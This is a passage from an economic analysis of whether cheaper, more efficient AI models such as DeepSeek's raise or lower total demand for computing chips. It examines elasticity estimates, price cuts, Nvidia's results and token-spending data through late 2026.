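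But Mixtral and V3 differed in ways that mattered to investors. Thompson gave three reasons for the panic: China had caught up with the leading American labs, V3 was cheap to train and run, and DeepSeek had managed this despite the chip ban. Mistral is French and faced no such ban, and Mixtral competed with GPT-3.5 when OpenAI already had GPT-4. Mixtral gave investors little reason to think that the best models could be trained and run without huge numbers of chips.

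V4 is a closer match because it is Chinese, very cheap and not far behind the leading American models. Fortune (2026) reported that the biggest early effects were on other Chinese companies. Shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, rose 10%, and those in two of DeepSeek's competitors fell by more than 9%. Perhaps investors had come to expect cheaper models to increase use, or had got used to DeepSeek. A calm market is evidence of what investors believe about chip demand, and they can be wrong, as at least some of them must have been in January 2025.

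### From efficiency to demand

Lyons quotes the V2 paper on the model's gains over DeepSeek's earlier 67-billion-parameter model. Training V2 took 172,800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, 42.5% less than the earlier model's 300,600. A server with eight H800s could generate up to 5.76 times as many tokens a second. If prices fell by the same factor, then under the elasticity formula an elasticity of 0.5 would cut total inference compute to 0.42 of its former level, while an elasticity of 1.5 would multiply it by 2.4. V2 was also a better model, which would attract some users even without a price cut.

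DeepSeek used more compute to train V2 and V3 than its older model, even as its training became more efficient. Lyons says V2 processed four times as many tokens as the older model with 40% fewer GPU-hours, but the 40% saving is per token, not for the whole run. According to Mohanty, the older model trained on 2 trillion tokens and V2 on 8.1 trillion. Multiplying these by each model's GPU-hours per trillion tokens gives about 600,000 GPU-hours for the older model and 1.4 million for V2. V3's pretraining took nearly 2.7 million, over four times as many as the older model. This is the pattern Jevons described, though a young company trying to catch up with OpenAI would probably have trained bigger models anyway.

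Lyons's cost comparison weakens the investors' premise that DeepSeek needed only about a twentieth of the compute. If it actually needed a fifth, total compute would fall by 55% instead of 78% at an elasticity of 0.5, and rise to 2.2 times its old level instead of 4.5 times at an elasticity of 1.5. Whether total compute rises or falls still depends on the elasticity, which can't be determined by comparing training costs.

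## Other analysts' arguments and the record of demand to late 2026

Analysts who commented on the January 2025 selloff had no good estimate of how strongly demand for language models responds to price. They argued instead from the history of computing, GPU rental prices, or the computing needs of reasoning models. Most agreed with Lyons that demand for chips would keep growing, though not always for his reasons. By late 2026, economists had published some estimates, and there were nearly two years of data on prices and sales.

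### Why most analysts expected more demand

Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, argued from history. On the day of the crash he posted that computing "obeys the gas law", meaning that making it dramatically cheaper expands the market for it (quoted in McKenna (2025), *DeepSeek caused a massive Nvidia and tech selloff*). People have kept finding uses for cheap computing, but its price fell over the decades largely because chips improved, and people had to buy the new chips to benefit. DeepSeek's savings came mostly from software and model design, which can also get more out of chips that companies already own.

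Stacy Rasgon, who covers chipmakers for the brokerage Bernstein, expected users to absorb any capacity that more efficient models freed. If they absorbed exactly that much, total compute would stay the same (the e = 1 case in the elasticity formula), whereas Nvidia's investors were hoping for growth. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also expected that more data centers would be needed, citing "Jevons Paradox and all that" in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*.

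On 31 January, SemiAnalysis called the Jevons argument "overhyped" but "closer to reality" than the idea that nobody needed more compute, because DeepSeek's models had already raised prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The price rise is a good sign that demand had grown faster than supply. But R1 had been out for only eleven days, and much of the new demand may have come from companies rushing to host it.

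SemiAnalysis also looked at earlier efficiency gains, citing estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls fourfold a year. It said the price of GPT-3-quality output had fallen 1,200-fold. Labs had still spent more in total, it argued, because they put the savings into better models. Lyons made a shorter version of this argument when he said that efficiency gains were nothing new for Nvidia.

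Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave the reason closest to Lyons's. He said investors had pictured AI as pretraining followed by inference and had overlooked the heavy computing needed to teach models to reason (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). Nvidia's January statement had already listed essentially the same three scaling laws as Lyons's post of 10 February. Lyons gave his own reasons for each law, but his agreement with Nvidia isn't quite independent support for its view.

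Thompson (2025), in *DeepSeek FAQ*, pointed out that DeepSeek's methods might achieve even more on Nvidia's better chips. Like Lyons's argument from scaling laws, this is a reason to think more compute would be useful, but not necessarily that it would be worth buying.

### The case against Nvidia

Two days before the crash, the investor Jeffrey Emanuel published a long argument against owning Nvidia's shares. He put the gross margin on its most advanced chips at over 90%, according to The Economist's *Nvidia is in danger of losing its monopoly-like margins*. *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* (Willison, 2025) summarizes his reasons for thinking this margin couldn't last. Nvidia's largest customers, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, were all designing their own chips. Startups such as Cerebras were building enormous chips that reduce the need to connect many small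 ones.

None of this requires demand for compute to fall. But Emanuel also thought DeepSeek's efficiency was bad news for Nvidia, and according to Willison's summary, V3 was trained about 45 times as efficiently as its competitors. That figure looks too high, since Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took roughly eleven times as many GPU-hours as V3.

Emanuel and Lyons differ most over software. Lyons had argued that DeepSeek's use of PTX did not make CUDA obsolete. Emanuel was worried about tools such as Triton and JAX, which help developers write programs that run on several companies' chips, and about language models that can convert old code. Lyons's point about PTX doesn't address either concern. Thompson also took the threat seriously. SegmentFault's *DeepSeek 常见问题解答*, a summary of his article, lists CUDA and the ability to combine many chips as Nvidia's two defenses and describes DeepSeek's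 efficiency as an alternative to paying Nvidia more.

Nvidia's margins have held up so far. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its gross margin was 74.8% and its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Emanuel may still be right, but anyone who sold in January 2025 expecting competition to cut Nvidia's profits soon was wrong.

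Other critics compare AI with the fiber-optic glut of around 2000. Telecom companies had borrowed heavily to lay cables because they expected internet traffic to soar, and it did. But new equipment let each cable carry far more data by sending many colors of light down a single strand. Capacity grew faster than traffic, prices collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, even though their customers' use of the network kept growing.

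The comparison is a fair warning that rising use doesn't guarantee profit. It fits the AI market of 2026 less well, because much of the fiber lay unused for years, whereas cloud companies have been running out of GPUs. A glut of chips would also clear sooner, since chips go out of date within a few years, but that would do little to help companies that had borrowed to buy them.

### Estimates of the elasticity

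Economists mainly objected that the Jevons paradox requires highly elastic demand, and the Kent Clark Center doubted that demand for AI was that elastic. Digitopoly was more sympathetic to Nadella, arguing that GPU use could rise or fall but that any fall would plausibly be small.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tried to measure the response. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can buy tokens from hundreds of models. The difficulty is that better models cost more and also attract more users, so buyers can look indifferent to price when they are really paying for quality. To get around this, the researchers compared companies that host the same open model at different prices. With 32,539 daily observations, they estimated an equation of this form:

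log(tokens) = −e × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and context length + fixed effects

The fixed effects absorb differences that have nothing to do with price, such as the quality of a model. Their choice matters a great deal:

| What the comparison holds fixed | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 |
| The model on each date, and lasting differences between hosts | 1.11 |

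Demirer and colleagues prefer the last estimate. Its standard error is 0.22, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. More importantly, it includes customers who switch from one host to another, which does not increase total demand. The elasticity of the whole market must therefore be smaller, and they conclude that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely.

That seems right for the short run. But 1.11 is a surprisingly low figure for identical models sold side by side, which suggests that many developers don't shop around from day to day. They might respond strongly to a large price cut that lasts a year. Demirer and colleagues accept this possibility, since companies need time to decide how to use language models. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so customers' decisions explain only part of the measured response.

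*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found demand inelastic overall, with some evidence that very cheap models led people to use them for many more tasks. The finding of inelastic demand relied partly on the heavy use of expensive models, but that evidence mixes the effects of price and quality, the same problem that produced the estimate of 0.55 above. Demand may therefore be more elastic than the study suggests.

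*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a higher figure, 1.42, but it comes from a simulation in which the price of tokens suddenly halves. Real buyers may behave differently from the simulated ones.

### The GPT-5.6 price cuts

In summer 2026 OpenAI provided something closer to an experiment. It had launched three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, on 9 July. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a half-price offer on Terra and Luna from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its own list prices, by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna. Dividing the logarithm of the rise in tokens by the logarithm of the fall in price gives a rough elasticity for each:

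| Model | Total discount from 30 July | Daily tokens compared with before | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 1.9 |
| Sol | none | 1.1 times | not applicable |

Sol's small rise suggests that the other two didn't grow just because they were new. But these are elasticities for single products, and customers may have switched from other models. OpenRouter says that about three quarters of the gain in Terra and Luna's share of tokens came from other labs. This is weak evidence of switching, because shares add up to 100%, so a gain for one model appears as a loss for others even if every token is new. Most other labs' token volumes rose a little, though Anthropic's didn't.

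So a good part of the growth was probably new to OpenRouter. It is harder to say whether total use grew as much, since the half-price offer gave developers who had been buying directly from OpenAI a reason to switch. In the six days after the offer ended, daily volume averaged 1.38 times its level during the offer, though OpenAI's list-price cuts were still in force.

Price also doesn't closely track compute per token. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the cuts to greater efficiency, and adds that cheap Chinese models had put it under pressure. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* says that one line of engineering work lowered the cost of serving a model by 20%. If that were the whole saving and compute per token fell by the same 20%, an 80% price cut would increase total compute at any elasticity above about 0.14. Most of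 the increase would come from OpenAI accepting a thinner margin rather than from the efficiency gains Jevons described.

### Prices, usage and spending

How far prices have fallen depends on what one measures. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a roughly 600-fold fall in token prices since 2020. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*, reported smaller falls over shorter periods, including one measured by the consultants Bain. Demirer and colleagues found both an enormous fall and no fall at all:

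| Measure | Period | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model of GPT-4's class (Demirer and colleagues) | Two years | Down about 1,000-fold |
| Token prices (Du) | 2020 to 2026 | Down about 600-fold |
| Price of a single token (Rogelberg) | 2023 to June 2026 | Down more than 90% |
| Token costs (Bain, in Rogelberg) | December 2024 to December 2025 | Halved |
| Average paid for input tokens on OpenRouter (Demirer and colleagues) | During 2025 | Roughly flat, at about $1 per million |

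The first and last rows are compatible because customers kept moving to better models. On a model capability index from 0 to 1, the median token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and from one scoring 0.44 in December. Bain's analysts likewise found that companies upgraded instead of keeping the savings. These findings support Lyons's prediction that the industry wouldn't settle for its existing level of intelligence. The prediction doesn't apply to every user, though. In December 2025, nine tenths of tokens still came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, when the best scored over 0.7.

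Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that companies' annual spending on access to models through programming interfaces rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. According to an index from the data company Silicon Data, which Rogelberg cites, spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action."

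Some customers were reaching their spending limits. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and reportedly capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. If such caps spread, they would push the market towards flat spending and an elasticity of 1.

The strongest evidence of demand for chips comes from Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its data center revenue was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. Its total revenue was $115.8 billion, and it expected about $130 billion in the following quarter. If its chips also delivered more computing per dollar than the year before, the compute it sold more than doubled. These figures exclude the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves.

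### Rising prices and scarce chips

Prices at the top of the market, however, have risen. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Customers who want the best models therefore can't count on paying less, but the increases don't mean that a given level of capability became more expensive, because the newer models are also better.

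Meanwhile, chips were scarce, and the glut that investors feared in January 2025 had not arrived. Tunguz quotes Huang as saying that cloud GPUs were sold out, and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, as calling the demand Amazon already had for 2028 "striking". A 2026 podcast published by Blockworks covered surging demand for old GPUs and a market that kept tightening. If efficiency had caused a glut, old chips would have been among the first to lose value.

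Scarcity also makes the paradox harder to test. The elasticity formula assumes that anyone who wants more compute can buy it at the market price. When every GPU is busy, a more efficient model produces more tokens from the same chips, but total compute can't rise until manufacturers deliver more chips. Growth in compute during 2026 therefore depended partly on how fast factories and data centers could expand. Extra demand would first raise GPU rental prices and lengthen waiting lists.

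### Growth with and without the paradox

a16z's *Jevons or Bust*, from a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, asks whether price is what holds demand back, and answers that it "seems like it, but it's a little hard to tell." Bain's figures show why. Token costs halved in 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level. If compute per token also halved, total compute rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. Whether efficiency caused that rise depends on how much consumption would have grown at the old price:

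| Assumed elasticity | Token growth due to lower prices | Token growth due to everything else | Total compute without the efficiency gain | Total compute with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.9 times | 3.9 times | 2.75 times |
| 1.1 | 2.1 times | 2.6 times | 2.6 times | 2.75 times |
| 2.46 | 5.5 times | none | unchanged | 2.75 times |

In the top row, compute nearly triples even though efficiency has reduced it by 29%. Slok's description fits the other two rows, but in the middle row, efficiency adds only about 7% to total compute. Bain's totals are the same in all three rows.

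Other factors also had a large effect on demand in these years. Models improved, and programmers began handing whole tasks to coding agents, which helped make programming nearly half of recent token use in the OpenRouter data that Demirer and colleagues studied. Bain found that each query used more tokens as agents took on harder work, much as Lyons had expected of reasoning models. Some companies, including Meta and Amazon, encouraged employees so strongly to use AI that people began to speak of "tokenmaxxing". Chip sales also depend on forecasts, because cloud companies order years ahead. Nvidia's revenue therefore reflects what those companies expect to sell as well as what customers are buying now.

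Cheaper tokens may also be behind some of this growth. An agent that works through millions of tokens on one programming task would have been too expensive for most companies at 2023 prices. Demirer and colleagues noticed that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it took users almost one for one from its predecessor, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheaper and less capable model launched the same month, seemed to bring in new use. Two launches are limited evidence, but if low prices make new kinds of product possible, demand will take months or years to respond, and an elasticity estimated from daily price changes will miss most of that response.
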